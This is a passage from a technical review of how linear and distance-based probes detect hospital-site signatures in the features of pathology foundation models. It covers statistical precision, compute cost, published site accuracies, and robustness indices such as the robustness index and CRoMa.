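*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, reports an opposing argument by Pimentel and colleagues that anyone who wants to know how much information the features hold should use the most powerful probe available. The argument has some merit for a bias check, because a hospital might later build a classifier with hidden layers on the same features, and that classifier could pick up site information that a linear probe cannot. But powerful probes are better at memorising their training data, so some researchers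 also run them on random labels as a control.

A cheap compromise is to run a small nonlinear probe beside the linear one. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) used one with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Leaving out its safeguard against overfitting, the formula is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which lets the decision boundary bend. With 1,536 features and five sites, the ReLU probe has 197,381 parameters, compared with 7,685 for the linear probe. Its training problem is no longer convex, so two runs can produce different weights.

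If the linear and nonlinear probes score about the same on held-out patients, the linear probe is probably missing little site information. Rahbar ran a network with 64 hidden units beside every linear probe, and the network's site scores stayed within 0.03 of the linear ones at every depth of every model. A clearly higher nonlinear score would mean that the features carry site information in a form that a flat boundary cannot fully use.

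A lower score from a nonlinear probe is weak evidence about the features, because the most likely cause is overfitting. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes trained on 600 examples per subject area. The nonlinear probes' probabilities matched the actual outcomes much less well, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting. The risk of overfitting is presumably greater with 126 training slides.

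### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the share of test patches for which the probe gives the true site the highest probability. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. To judge that, the reader needs to know at least what a probe could score without using the image.

The score a classifier can get by always naming the largest site depends on how evenly the sites contribute patches, unless the researcher reports balanced accuracy. In TCGA-LUSC-5, always answering "Prince Charles Hospital" would be right for about 38% of all the available patches. Its balanced accuracy would be only 20%, because it would be right for all of one site's patches and none of the other four sites'.

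Rahbar's chance-corrected score *d* is the gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain. A probe would have this score if it correctly identified the site of a fraction *d* of the patches and guessed the rest at random. With two sites, a balanced accuracy of 90% corresponds to *d* = 0.80, because the probe would identify 80% of the patches and guess half of the other 20% correctly. With five sites, the same accuracy corresponds to *d* = 0.875, because only one guess in five is correct and guessing adds just 2.5 points to the 87.5%. Real probes tend instead to confuse sites that resemble each other, so a table of which sites the probe mistakes for which is more informative than any single score.

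Rahbar also replaces negative scores with zero, which is harmless for site but can inflate the scores of weak signals. A probe that has learned nothing will score above chance on some splits and below it on others, so setting the below-chance scores to zero makes the average positive.

### How precise is a score of 90%?

The test set of TCGA-LUSC-5 has about 75,000 patches from 63 slides, one per patient. Suppose a probe gets 90% of the patches right. If *n* test results are independent, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy *a* is

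$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With *n* = 75,000 this gives a margin of 0.2 percentage points, which is far too small. The patches are not 75,000 independent tests, because an unusual stain on one slide may cause errors on hundreds of patches at once. At the other extreme, if the probe got either all or none of each slide's patches right, the effective sample size would be the 63 slides, and the margin would be 7.4 points.

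The truth usually lies in between. Let *r* be the correlation between two patches from the same slide in whether the probe classifies them correctly, and *m* the number of patches per slide. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)r.$$

Here *m* is about 1,190. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of about 120, so the 75,000 patches carry about as much information as 625 independent ones.

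| Patches from the same slide | Effective number of patches | 95% margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 75,000 | 0.2 points |
| Weakly correlated (*r* = 0.1) | 625 | 2.4 points |
| All right or all wrong (*r* = 1) | 63 | 7.4 points |

If *r* is 0.1, the effective number cannot exceed 630, however many patches are taken from the same slides. Halving the margin takes four times as many slides, or about 250 in the test set. Hai and Li (2026) derive the same fourfold rule for probes that look for social bias in language models in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*

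The design effect assumes equal numbers of patches per slide, and *r* is rarely known in advance. A cluster bootstrap avoids both problems. The researcher draws 63 slides at random from the 63 test slides, allowing repeats, and recomputes the accuracy using all the patches from each drawn slide. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the accuracies form the confidence interval. *Have I Seen Enough?* resampled whole groups in this way. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) resampled medical facts, keeping all variants of each fact together.

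### Repeated splits

The bootstrap resamples the test patients but keeps the trained probe fixed. Different training patients would have produced a different probe. The simplest way to see how much this matters is to redraw the patient split many times, training and scoring a new probe each time. Rahbar did this with 50 splits and found that a single split could move a site score by 0.03 to 0.05.

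When the signal is weaker, the result depends more on how the data are split. On one split, a probe for autism scored 0.241 on the features of a pretrained brain-scan model and 0.084 on those of an untrained copy. Over 50 splits the gap shrank from 0.157 to 0.023, so the first split alone would have suggested a benefit of pretraining that was not there.

One published example is PathoROB, a benchmark of 20 pathology foundation models. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute behind it, the team repeated its probes 20 times on each of three datasets and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals.

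Repeated splits reuse the same patients, so their results are not independent. Running 5,000 splits instead of 50 would estimate the average over splits almost exactly, but it would not show how the score would change with new patients from the same hospitals. The spread of the individual results, which Rahbar reports, is therefore more useful than a standard error that shrinks with every repeat.

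Repeating the training on one fixed split measures even less, because it captures only the randomness of the training algorithm and not the effect of which patients were chosen. Kömen and colleagues did this in a separate tumour experiment, training each probe five times on the same splits and reporting the standard deviation. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* warns of the same limitation in its own five-run intervals. A penalised linear probe trained to convergence on identical features gives practically the same answer every time, so its interval would have almost no width.

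### Scores near 100%

Site probes often score so high that the differences between models become meaningless. In de Jong and colleagues' experiment, probes predicted the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy from Phikon-v2's features and with 98.7% accuracy from either Phikon's or EXAONEPath's. On 2,000 patches, that is 14 errors for Phikon-v2 and 26 for each of the others. Each slide supplied ten patches, so two hard-to-classify slides could account for the difference. The 0.6-point gap is also smaller than the standard deviations across the five test folds, which were between 0.7 and 1.2 points. The experiment shows that all three models encode the centre strongly, but it cannot rank them.

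A perfect test score still leaves uncertainty about the probe's true error rate. If a probe predicts the right site for all 63 test slides, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, but a probe with a true error rate of 4.6% would still classify all 63 correctly about one time in 20.

There is also a limit that more data would not remove. Hai and Li model two classes as bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, with centres *s* standard deviations apart. The best possible AUROC is then

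$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.98 at *s* = 3 and 0.998 at *s* = 4. By *s* = 8 it differs from 1 by less than one part in 100 million. In sentences with an explicit marker of a person's group, such as "he" or "she", Hai and Li measured separations from about 8 to 40. The AUROC was about 1.0 throughout, so a fivefold difference in separation left no visible trace in the score.

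Held-out cross-entropy can reveal a difference between models even when their probes are equally accurate. For example, probes trained on two models might both name the right hospital for every test patch, but one gives that hospital a probability of 60% each time, for a cross-entropy of 0.51, and the other gives it 99%, for a cross-entropy of 0.01. The second model's features separate the hospitals more clearly. Alain and Bengio reported error rates instead of cross-entropy because the error rate is often what matters most. Cross-entropy is more useful for comparing several models when the hospital can be identified from the features of each.

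A few confident mistakes can decide a ranking based on cross-entropy, because a single patch whose true site gets a probability of 0.01% adds as much to the total as about 900 patches at 99%. The cross-entropy also depends on the size of the weights, and hence on the penalty. If the sites are perfectly separable, the weakest penalty tried will tend to score best on the validation data, so the result partly depends on how weak a penalty the researcher included. A fair comparison needs the same scaling, the same list of penalties and the same patients for every model.

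Another option is to measure how difficult it is to predict the labels from the features. Belinkov describes a proposal by Voita and Titov to compute the length of the shortest message that would convey all the labels to someone who already has the features. The message is short when a simple probe can predict the labels easily. Two models whose probes both reach 99% can therefore get different values if one needs a more complicated probe or more training slides to get there.

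## Computing cost and what access to the model is needed

Nearly all the computing goes into producing the feature vectors, so trying several penalties, splits and models adds little computation. The researcher produces the vectors once per patch, stores them, and can then reuse them to probe for site, scanner, sex or any other labelled variable. Each new variable needs only a new column of labels and another small classifier.

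### An estimate for 250,000 patches

This example uses a dataset the size of TCGA-LUSC-5, with 250,000 patches from five sites, and a vision transformer with 1.1 billion parameters, about the size of GigaPath. The transformer divides each patch into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. A 224-pixel patch divided into 14-pixel squares gives 256 tokens, and the model adds a class token that summarises the whole patch, making 257.

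The figures that follow are estimates. Multiplying a number by a weight and adding the result to a running total takes two operations, and nearly every weight acts once on each token. One forward pass therefore takes about

$$2 \times (1.1\times10^{9}) \times 257 \approx 5.7\times10^{11}$$

operations, and 250,000 patches take about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

The linear probe for 1,536 features and five sites has only 7,685 parameters. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each training example, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Over 150,000 training patches and 20 epochs, that comes to

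$$6 \times 7{,}685 \times 150{,}000 \times 20 \approx 1.4\times10^{11},$$

a million times fewer than extraction. At four bytes per number, the 250,000 vectors fill about 1.5 GB.

The extraction estimate above is close to a published figure, at 7% lower. *DistillPath* (Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva, 2026) reports 608 billion operations per patch for H-optimus-0, a pathology model with 1.13 billion parameters and 1,536 features. The estimate is lower partly because it is for a slightly smaller model and leaves out the step that compares tokens with one another.

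Extracting the vectors takes far less than a million times as long as training the probe. Kaspar and colleagues measured 181 patches per second for H-optimus-0 on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, or 23 minutes for 250,000 patches. Sildnes and colleagues needed 0.34 seconds per epoch to train a probe on 67,655 vectors of 1,536 numbers. At that rate, 20 epochs on 150,000 vectors would take about 15 seconds, roughly a ninetieth of the extraction time. The probe does so little arithmetic that most of its training time is presumably spent moving data.

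### What researchers report

Extraction time depends heavily on hardware. The same model processed 7.4 patches per second on a MacBook Pro, so the 23-minute extraction would take more than nine hours there. Both timings cover only the model's own computation. In *Going Beyond H&E and Oncology*, Gallagher-Syed, Pontarini and colleagues (2024) took 300 minutes to extract GigaPath features from 237,000 patches (13 per second), with GPU memory use peaking at 4.6 GB. ResNet18, which has a hundredth as many parameters, still took 38 minutes on the same patches, so some of the time probably went into loading images.

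Preparing slides can take longer than running the model. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports timings for ten CAMELYON16 slides on an H100, a data-centre GPU. With one foundation model, finding the tissue and cutting out the patches took the most time. Running five models in turn multiplied the total time by only 2.25, which implies that preparing a slide took about twice as long as extracting its features with one model.

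Researchers can save much of this time by sampling patches. *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark of 23 models, needed under 500 GPU-hours to extract features from about two million ready-made patches, compared with an estimated 10,000 or more for whole slides. The 210 slides of TCGA-LUSC-5 contain about 1.3 million usable patches, so Kömen and colleagues avoided four-fifths of the work by sampling 250,000 of them.

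Far fewer patches would have given nearly the same precision. If the correlation between patches on a slide is 0.1, then 100 patches from each test slide give the same 2.4-point margin of error as the full test set. At 100 patches per slide, the whole dataset would have 21,000 patches, which the MacBook could process in about 47 minutes.

Once the features are extracted, an ordinary CPU is enough to train the probes. Kömen and colleagues extracted features on GPUs with at least 24 GB of memory and stored about 1 TB of data, but the feature vectors took up so little of this that a standard CPU could handle all their experiments. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, used about 15 hours of A100 time to extract features with eight models, then trained 864 linear probes on one CPU in under 30 minutes, or about two seconds each. Those probes predicted tissue types and diagnoses, but a site probe involves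 the same calculation. Sildnes and colleagues trained their probes on a GPU, using about 1 GB of its memory with 256 vectors per batch.

Probing takes similarly little computing outside pathology. Rahbar used a GPU only to extract features from brain scans, and reports that two added controls, an untrained copy of the model and the raw image, took a few GPU-hours. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes running five frozen models of brain-wave recordings and their probes on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

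Probing for a new label takes almost no extra computing because the extracted vectors can be reused, but any change to the pixels requires extracting new vectors. Kömen and colleagues tested nine models on the original patches and on two colour-normalised versions, so they needed 27 sets of vectors for each dataset.

### The feature-inspect framework

Sildnes and colleagues packaged the procedure as feature-inspect, an open-source Python tool designed for a computer with a single consumer-grade GPU. The user supplies the feature vectors and a label for each one, in the same order. The label can be a possible source of bias, such as site, or something clinically relevant, such as tumour type. The tool offers two tests.

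The linear probe returns an accuracy, and the UMAP plot shows each vector as a point on a flat page. UMAP links every vector to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close together. The user colours the points by hospital and looks for regions where they all come from the same one. A web page lets the user hide individual hospitals, change the plot's settings and compare the result with a plot of the raw pixels. This comparison helps to show whether the clusters reflect anything beyond obvious differences in colour or shape.

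The plots are harder to interpret than the probe's accuracy. Flattening more than a thousand dimensions into two loses information, and the clusters can change with the settings and the number of points. Sildnes and colleagues therefore recommend making several plots with different sample sizes, and use the probe's accuracy as a numerical check on them. In the package's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *feature-inspect* page, the developers recommend using the numerical scores cautiously too. Plots also need more memory, about 17 GB on a GPU for 100,000 vectors.

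Both tests can also run while a model is training. The tool connects to MONAI, a widely used software library for medical imaging, and the developer chooses how often to run the tests, for example every 20 epochs. A developer who sees site accuracy rising can change the data or the training method before using the rest of the planned computing time.

Sildnes and colleagues tried the tool on two models, using TCGA's lung squamous cancer slides. The first, Phikon-v2, is a foundation model trained on about 460 million patches. Sildnes and colleagues give its size as one billion parameters, but the documentation of LazySlide, a slide-analysis library, lists 303 million. The smaller figure fits with how its developer, Owkin (2024), describes it: a "large" vision transformer, a class below the 1.1-billion-parameter "giants". The second is an InceptionV4 network that the researchers trained themselves,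 without labels, on 189,322 patches from the lung slides. It learned to match altered copies of the same patch and distinguish them from other patches.

They cut square patches 1,024 pixels wide, shrank them to 299 pixels and normalised the colours. For the probe they kept the five largest sites, balanced the number of patches and split the data by patient, which left 67,655 patches for training. Averaged over three splits, the probe correctly classified the site for 63.2% of patches using Phikon-v2's features and 34% using the self-trained model's, compared with 20% by chance. The sites also overlapped less in the UMAP plot for Phikon-v2, especially the Mayo Clinic, Asterand Bioscience and one other, than in the plot for the self-trained model, where they were mixed together.

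Longer vectors cannot explain the difference, because Phikon-v2's are shorter, at 1,024 numbers against 1,536. Sildnes and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data, or with more parameters, pick up finer site signatures. They did not test this, and the self-trained model may capture less of everything, including disease. They accept that Phikon-v2 might do better on other tasks. They also say that Phikon-v2 "uses" site artefacts, which neither test can show.

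De Jong and colleagues' probes reached 99.3% site accuracy on features from the same model, Phikon-v2, but with other centres, several organs and different image preparation. Site accuracy therefore depends on the dataset and how the patches are prepared as well as on the model, so neither figure describes Phikon-v2 alone.

### Why the probe does not need the model's weights

Sildnes and colleagues call their method model-agnostic, meaning it works on any model that turns an image into a vector. They point out that freezing a network and attaching a new layer is equivalent to exporting its feature vectors and training a separate linear model on them.

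The probe's gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the weights, shows why. For a patch with feature vector *h*, let *p* be the probe's list of site probabilities and *y* a list with 1 for the true site and 0 for the others. Without the penalty, the gradients of the cross-entropy are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p-y)\,h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p-y.$$

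These formulas depend on the frozen model only through its output vectors, *h*, so training the probe does not require access to the model's weights or backpropagating through the model.

The equivalence is exact only if the model gives the same vector every time it processes a patch. The researcher therefore has to switch off random elements such as dropout, which disables some units during training. If the researcher randomly recolours or rotates the patches between epochs, they have to extract the vectors again.

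A company could keep its model private and let an outside auditor probe exported vectors, or offer a service that returns a vector for each submitted image. A service that returns only a diagnosis would not be enough. Someone also has to be able to run the model. One of the five brain-wave models had a component that depended on software for Nvidia GPUs, and the researchers had to rewrite it before the model would run on their laptop.

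Koyun published feature vectors for five of the eight models, but the licences of UNI, CONCH and Virchow2 did not allow this, so users must obtain those models and extract the features themselves. The published vectors include patches from the five hospitals of the Camelyon17 dataset, which would allow a site probe without access to the models. However, Koyun split those patches at random, and a site probe would need slide or patient identifiers to avoid putting patches from the same slide or patient in both the training and test sets.

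### What the user still has to supply and choose

The probe cannot run without site labels. TCGA publishes its site codes, but a data owner who removes hospital names to protect privacy also removes these labels. The probe also cannot test for scanner model, stain batch or any other variable if the laboratory did not record it.

The choice of layer can change the score considerably. In Rahbar's main experiment, the chance-corrected site score for a model pretrained on brain scans rose from 0.71 at the first of five stages to 0.95 at the last. The vectors also grew from 48 to 768 numbers, so their greater length may account for some of the rise. For a bias check, the natural choice is the layer that the downstream classifier will use, usually the last. An auditor who receives only the final vectors cannot examine earlier layers.

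Pooling, the way the model's tokens are combined into one vector, also matters. For most pathology models, de Jong and colleagues used the class token. For Virchow and Virchow2 they used the default, which joins the class token to the average of the patch tokens and doubles the vector's length from 1,280 to 2,560, but they also tested the class token alone. Kömen and colleagues used only the class token, so the two papers' scores for "Virchow" may be based on different vectors.

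Feature vectors differ in length even more between models. In Kömen and colleagues' study, they ranged from 384 to 2,048 numbers. With five sites, a probe on 384 features has 1,925 parameters and a probe on 2,560 features has 12,805, so the larger probe can separate the sites in more ways and can overfit more easily. Researchers can first reduce every vector to the same length. For a gene-expression benchmark, Kaspar and colleagues kept the 256 combinations of features that varied most in each model. This makes the probes equal in size but can discard a site signature that varies little.

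Two people can also get different vectors from the same weights if they prepare the images differently. For three of the eight models, Koyun adjusted the colours with standard values for everyday photographs instead of the values the models' developers specify, and warns that this affects comparisons between models. Exported vectors should therefore come with a record of the patch size, magnification, colour adjustment, layer and pooling.

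### The cost of the alternatives

The 2025 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* ranks linear probing as needing the least computation of the ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. The table gives rough estimates for the same 1.1-billion-parameter model.

| Procedure | Estimated operations | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Train a site probe on stored vectors | 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | Vectors and site labels |
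| Extract vectors from 250,000 patches | 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Images and a way to run the model |
| Fine-tune the whole model for 20 epochs | 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | Images, labels and the weights |
| Pretrain again, with one pass over 1.3 billion patches | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | The pretraining images, with labels for balancing |
| Rescan the slides on one more machine and extract again | 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, plus the scanning | The glass slides and a way to run the model |

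Fine-tuning means continuing to train the model's own weights, here to predict site. It takes about 36 times as many operations as extraction, and the researcher has to repeat it for every variable. The weights, their gradients and the two running averages that Adam stores for each weight would fill nearly 18 GB of memory before the first patch is loaded. Fine-tuning shows whether the model can learn to recognise the site, whereas the probe tests whether the existing features reveal it. According to the review, difficult tasks, such as outlining tumours in fine detail, often need fine-tuning anyway. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for such a task should probe the new version, since a result for the old features may no longer apply.

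Retraining on balanced data can take little compute or a great deal, depending on what is retrained. Training a new tumour classifier on stored vectors takes about as much compute as training a probe. Retraining the foundation model takes far more, even for small networks. Sildnes and colleagues' self-trained model took about three days to train, while its probe took about 30 seconds, including validation and logging. Kaspar and colleagues used 24 to 29 GPU-hours to train a 22-million-parameter model to imitate larger ones. A single pass over the 1.3 billion patches used for GigaPath would take more than 15,000 times as many operations as the extraction in the table, and pretraining usually processes several versions of each image.

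Rescanning the same slides separates the scanner's contribution from the patients', which a site probe cannot do. It adds little computing, because each new image needs only one forward pass. The main expense is finding the glass slides, moving them and paying for time on another scanner. For an archive like TCGA, with its many contributing institutions, that could take far longer than the computing.

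## Site accuracy in pathology models and how much of the feature space site occupies

Researchers have yet to report a pathology foundation model whose features do not reveal the source hospital. Most published linear probes predict the hospital correctly more than 90% of the time, so probe accuracy does little to distinguish the models. Measures based on the distances between feature vectors vary far more from model to model. They show that, even when two models have the same probe accuracy, site can be a minor factor in how one model's features are arranged and the main factor in the other's.

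### Accuracies from 2024 to 2026

The broadest comparison is PathoROB, published in June 2026. BIFOLD reports that linear probes identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy across the benchmark's 20 models, averaged over three datasets. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens describe these datasets in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026). Camelyon has tumour and normal lymph node tissue from two hospitals, TCGA 4×4 has four cancer types from four centres, and Tolkach-ESCA has six kinds of oesophageal tissue from three centres. Each combination of tissue class and centre contributes equally, so guessing the hospital would average about 36% accuracy.

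BIFOLD's confidence intervals leave out the variation in accuracy that comes from some datasets being harder than others for all models. The intervals are therefore useful for comparing models, but too narrow to predict accuracy on a new set of hospitals.

In their five-site experiment, de Jong and colleagues reported figures for individual models. They used logistic regression, which is a linear softmax probe, to predict both the site and the cancer type of 2,000 patches.

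| Model | Site accuracy | Cancer-type accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| EXAONEPath | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow2 (class token) | 95.7% | 78.6% |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| H-optimus-0 | 94.8% | 76.7% |
| GigaPath | 93.4% | 71.1% |
| Virchow (class token) | 93.2% | 72.7% |
| SRA-MoCo v3 | 69.2% | 48.6% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 25% on either task, but every model predicted site better than cancer type. This does not prove that the models represent site better than disease, because some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer, whereas stain colour covers the whole patch. SRA-MoCo v3, the outlier with the lowest score, is a small model trained on a single tissue type and designed to be more robust. Its features also predict cancer type poorly, so it may carry less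 information overall.

It is unclear whether patches from the same slide ended up in both the training and test folds. If they did, the values in both columns are too high. But such a leak cannot explain site accuracies above 90% in general, because Kömen and colleagues split by patient in their 2024 study of nine models and still got over 90% for most of them on the five sites of TCGA-LUSC-5. Their probes were almost perfect on the two hospitals of CAMELYON16.

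Site-prediction accuracy is lower when there are more hospitals to choose from. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted the institution from the features of three models, separately for each organ.

| Tissue (TCGA) | Institutions | UNI | GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 12 | 71.7% | 59.1% | 52.0% |
| Kidney | 8 | 78.7% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
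| Breast | 13 | 67.5% | 73.7% | 56.3% |
| Colon | 9 | 66.0% | 64.4% | 53.7% |

The F1 scores were much lower than the accuracies, for example 0.27 for Virchow on lung, probably because the classifier recognised the large contributing sites and missed many of the small ones. The paper's main text does not specify the classifier or whether the split was by patient, so these figures are hard to compare with the others.

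For comparison, Lin and colleagues also trained a network specifically to recognise institutions, using 27 other cancer types, and then tested its features on the lung and kidney patches. Accuracy was 76.2% on lung and 81.8% on kidney. UNI, which was not trained to recognise institutions, came within five percentage points on lung and about three on kidney.

### Why equal probe scores can hide different feature spaces

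In de Jong and colleagues' table, UNI and Virchow2 differ in site accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or two patches out of 2,000. A linear probe can score almost the same on very different feature spaces because its weights are fitted to each one. If the site difference is small but consistent, the fitted probe can give it a large weight and everything else a weight near zero.

Distance-based classifiers treat all directions in the feature space alike, so the directions with the largest differences determine the result. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) gives a patch the most common label among the *k* training patches closest to it. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the training vectors of each hospital and picks the hospital whose average is closest to the patch.

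Suppose a model describes each patch with two numbers, one for how densely the cells are packed and one for the stain.

| Patch | Hospital | Cell density | Stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 74 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 32 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 68 | 2 |

A linear probe can classify all four patches correctly with a boundary at a stain value of 1.5. But the nearest neighbour of patch 1 is patch 3, from hospital B, at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx 2.2$, while the other patch from hospital A is 44 away. The other three patches are also closest to a patch from the wrong hospital, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gets all four wrong. The average patch is (52, 1) for hospital A and (50, 2) for B. Patch 1 is 22 from A's average and about 20 from B's, so a nearest-centroid classifier assigns it to B. This classifier gets two of the four patches wrong because a chance difference of two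 units in average density outweighs the reliable difference in stain.

Now suppose that a second model produces the same numbers, but with the stain value multiplied by 100. The linear probe divides its stain weight by 100 and gives exactly the same answers as before. But patches from different hospitals are now at least 100 apart, and patches from the same hospital at most 44, so both distance-based classifiers get all four right. In general, if a model stretches the site direction by a factor *c*, the squared distance between two patches is

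$$(\text{difference in biology})^2 + c^2\,(\text{difference in site})^2.$$

The probe's accuracy does not depend on *c*, unless *c* is so small that a penalty or early stopping keeps the probe from reaching the large weight it needs. Putting each feature on a common scale would remove the difference between these two toy models, but it would not work reliably in a real model, where the site difference may be spread thinly over hundreds of features that also vary with the tissue.

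Kömen and colleagues ran all three classifiers on the same patches, with *k* set to 5. For most models, the two distance-based classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy on CAMELYON16 and 75% on TCGA-LUSC-5. These accuracies were lower than the linear probe's but far above chance, so in most of these models site affects the distances between features enough to be detected without a linear probe. The linear probe was also accurate on Virchow's features, but the distance-based classifiers extracted less site information from them than from those of UNI, GigaPath or Phikon.

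The gap between the two kinds of classifier is larger for Virchow2. Grisi and colleagues ran k-NN classifiers on the three datasets that PathoROB used for its linear probes. With Virchow2's features, k-NN predicted the centre correctly for 95.7% of Camelyon patches, 58.9% of TCGA 4×4 patches and 53.8% of Tolkach-ESCA patches, an average of 69%. The lowest linear-probe average for any PathoROB model was 88%. Part of the gap may come from *k*, which Grisi and colleagues chose to suit predicting tissue class rather than centre.

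### Counting neighbours with the robustness index

De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index to measure whether disease or site has more influence on which patches lie close together. For each patch *i*, they find the *k* = 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They then count how many of the neighbours share the patch's cancer type *y* and how many share its medical centre *c*, and divide one total by the other:

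$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}.$$

Here *j* runs over the neighbours of patch *i*, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An index above 1 means that a patch's neighbours share its cancer type more often than its centre.

UNI scored 0.88 on the index and Virchow2 scored 1.2, although their probe accuracies were nearly identical. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the probe accuracy is for Virchow2's class token alone and the index may have used its longer default vector. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, and the only one whose features let a k-NN classifier predict cancer type more accurately than centre.

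The index has a narrower range than its formula suggests. In a feature space that contains no centre information, some neighbours would still share a centre by chance. With De Jong and colleagues' 20 groups of patches, about a quarter would, so the index would be about 4, not infinity as they expect. By the same reasoning, a space organised only by centre would score about 0.25. Neighbours that share both cancer type and centre, including patches from the same slide, add equally to both totals and pull the index towards 1. Both effects make the gap between 0.88 and 1.2 more substantial than it looks.

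PathoROB's later version ignores neighbours that match on both properties or on neither. For each patch, let $SO_i$ be the number of neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and $OS_i$ the number with another class from the same centre. The new index is

$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)},$$

which runs from 0 to 1, with the break-even point at 0.5 instead of 1. Take a patch with 50 neighbours, of which 30 match on both properties, 12 on class only, 4 on centre only and 4 on neither. The old index is 42/34, or 1.24, and the new one is 12/16, or 0.75.

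The two scales are easy to confuse because nearly equal scores can mean different things on each. UNI's score of 0.88 from 2025 meant that centre slightly outweighed cancer type. Ebbert and Della Corte quote a range of 0.463 to 0.877 from the PathoROB preprint, where 0.877 means that biology clearly outweighs centre.

### Distances and principal components

An index summarises thousands of neighbourhoods in one number. Kömen and colleagues also examined individual distances in four models (CTransPath, Phikon, UNI and Virchow). They picked a random tumour patch from CAMELYON16 and measured its distance to 1,000 patches from its own slide, 5,000 from five other tumour slides at the same hospital, and 5,000 from five tumour slides at the other hospital. Each slide contributed equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

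Within the reference patch's own slide, tumour patches were closer to it than normal patches were. On other slides, the distances for the two kinds largely overlapped. The closest patches from the same hospital were clearly nearer than the closest from the other hospital, and tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. A program that groups patches by distance would therefore struggle to put the two hospitals' tumours together. The experiment used only one reference patch and 11 slides, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

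Kömen and colleagues then used principal component analysis on TCGA-LUSC-5 to find where the site information lies in the feature space. This method finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They repeated the k-NN site prediction using only the first 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 components. For UNI and Phikon, ten components gave almost the same accuracy as the full vectors of 1,024 and 768 numbers. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30 components.

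So site is present in the highest-variance directions, which a downstream classifier can probably use easily. But the ten components may not hold all the site information. The k-NN classifier depends mostly on high-variance directions even when it has the full vector, so dropping the others was unlikely to reduce its accuracy much. A linear probe can also use the low-variance directions, and its higher accuracy suggests that they contain additional site information.

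Kömen and colleagues found further support for this by measuring how well each component alone distinguished pairs of sites, using AUROC. Many of the components with the most variance separated the sites well, but so did various others, and the pattern differed between models. Deleting the top few components would therefore leave some of the site signature behind, and would also remove much of whatever else varies in those directions.

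The dataset probably exaggerates the share of variation due to site. TCGA-LUSC-5 covers only one cancer, so it lacks much of the biological variation that a foundation model normally has to represent. In a dataset covering many organs, differences between organs would presumably take up some of the leading components.

### A margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues identify a serious weakness in PathoROB's index, which silently skips every patch that has no informative neighbour among its *k* nearest. On Camelyon, where *k* was 11, 86 to 93% of these neighbours were uninformative because they matched the patch on both tissue class and hospital. Only 10 to 46% of the patches contributed to the index, depending on the model, so two models' scores can be based on different sets of patches. Weighting the neighbours by distance hardly changed the ranking of the models, which suggests that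 the fixed neighbourhood is the main problem.

Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary. For each patch, it averages the cosine distances to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals ($d^{SO}$) and to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital ($d^{OS}$). Patches from the same slide do not count. The margin is

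$$\mathrm{CRoMa} = \frac{d^{OS}-d^{SO}}{d^{OS}+d^{SO}}.$$

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when matching tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. A margin of 0.20 means that the different tissue is 1.5 times as far away as the matching tissue (1.2/0.8). Multiplying all of a model's distances by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so a model does not score better just because its vectors are more spread out.

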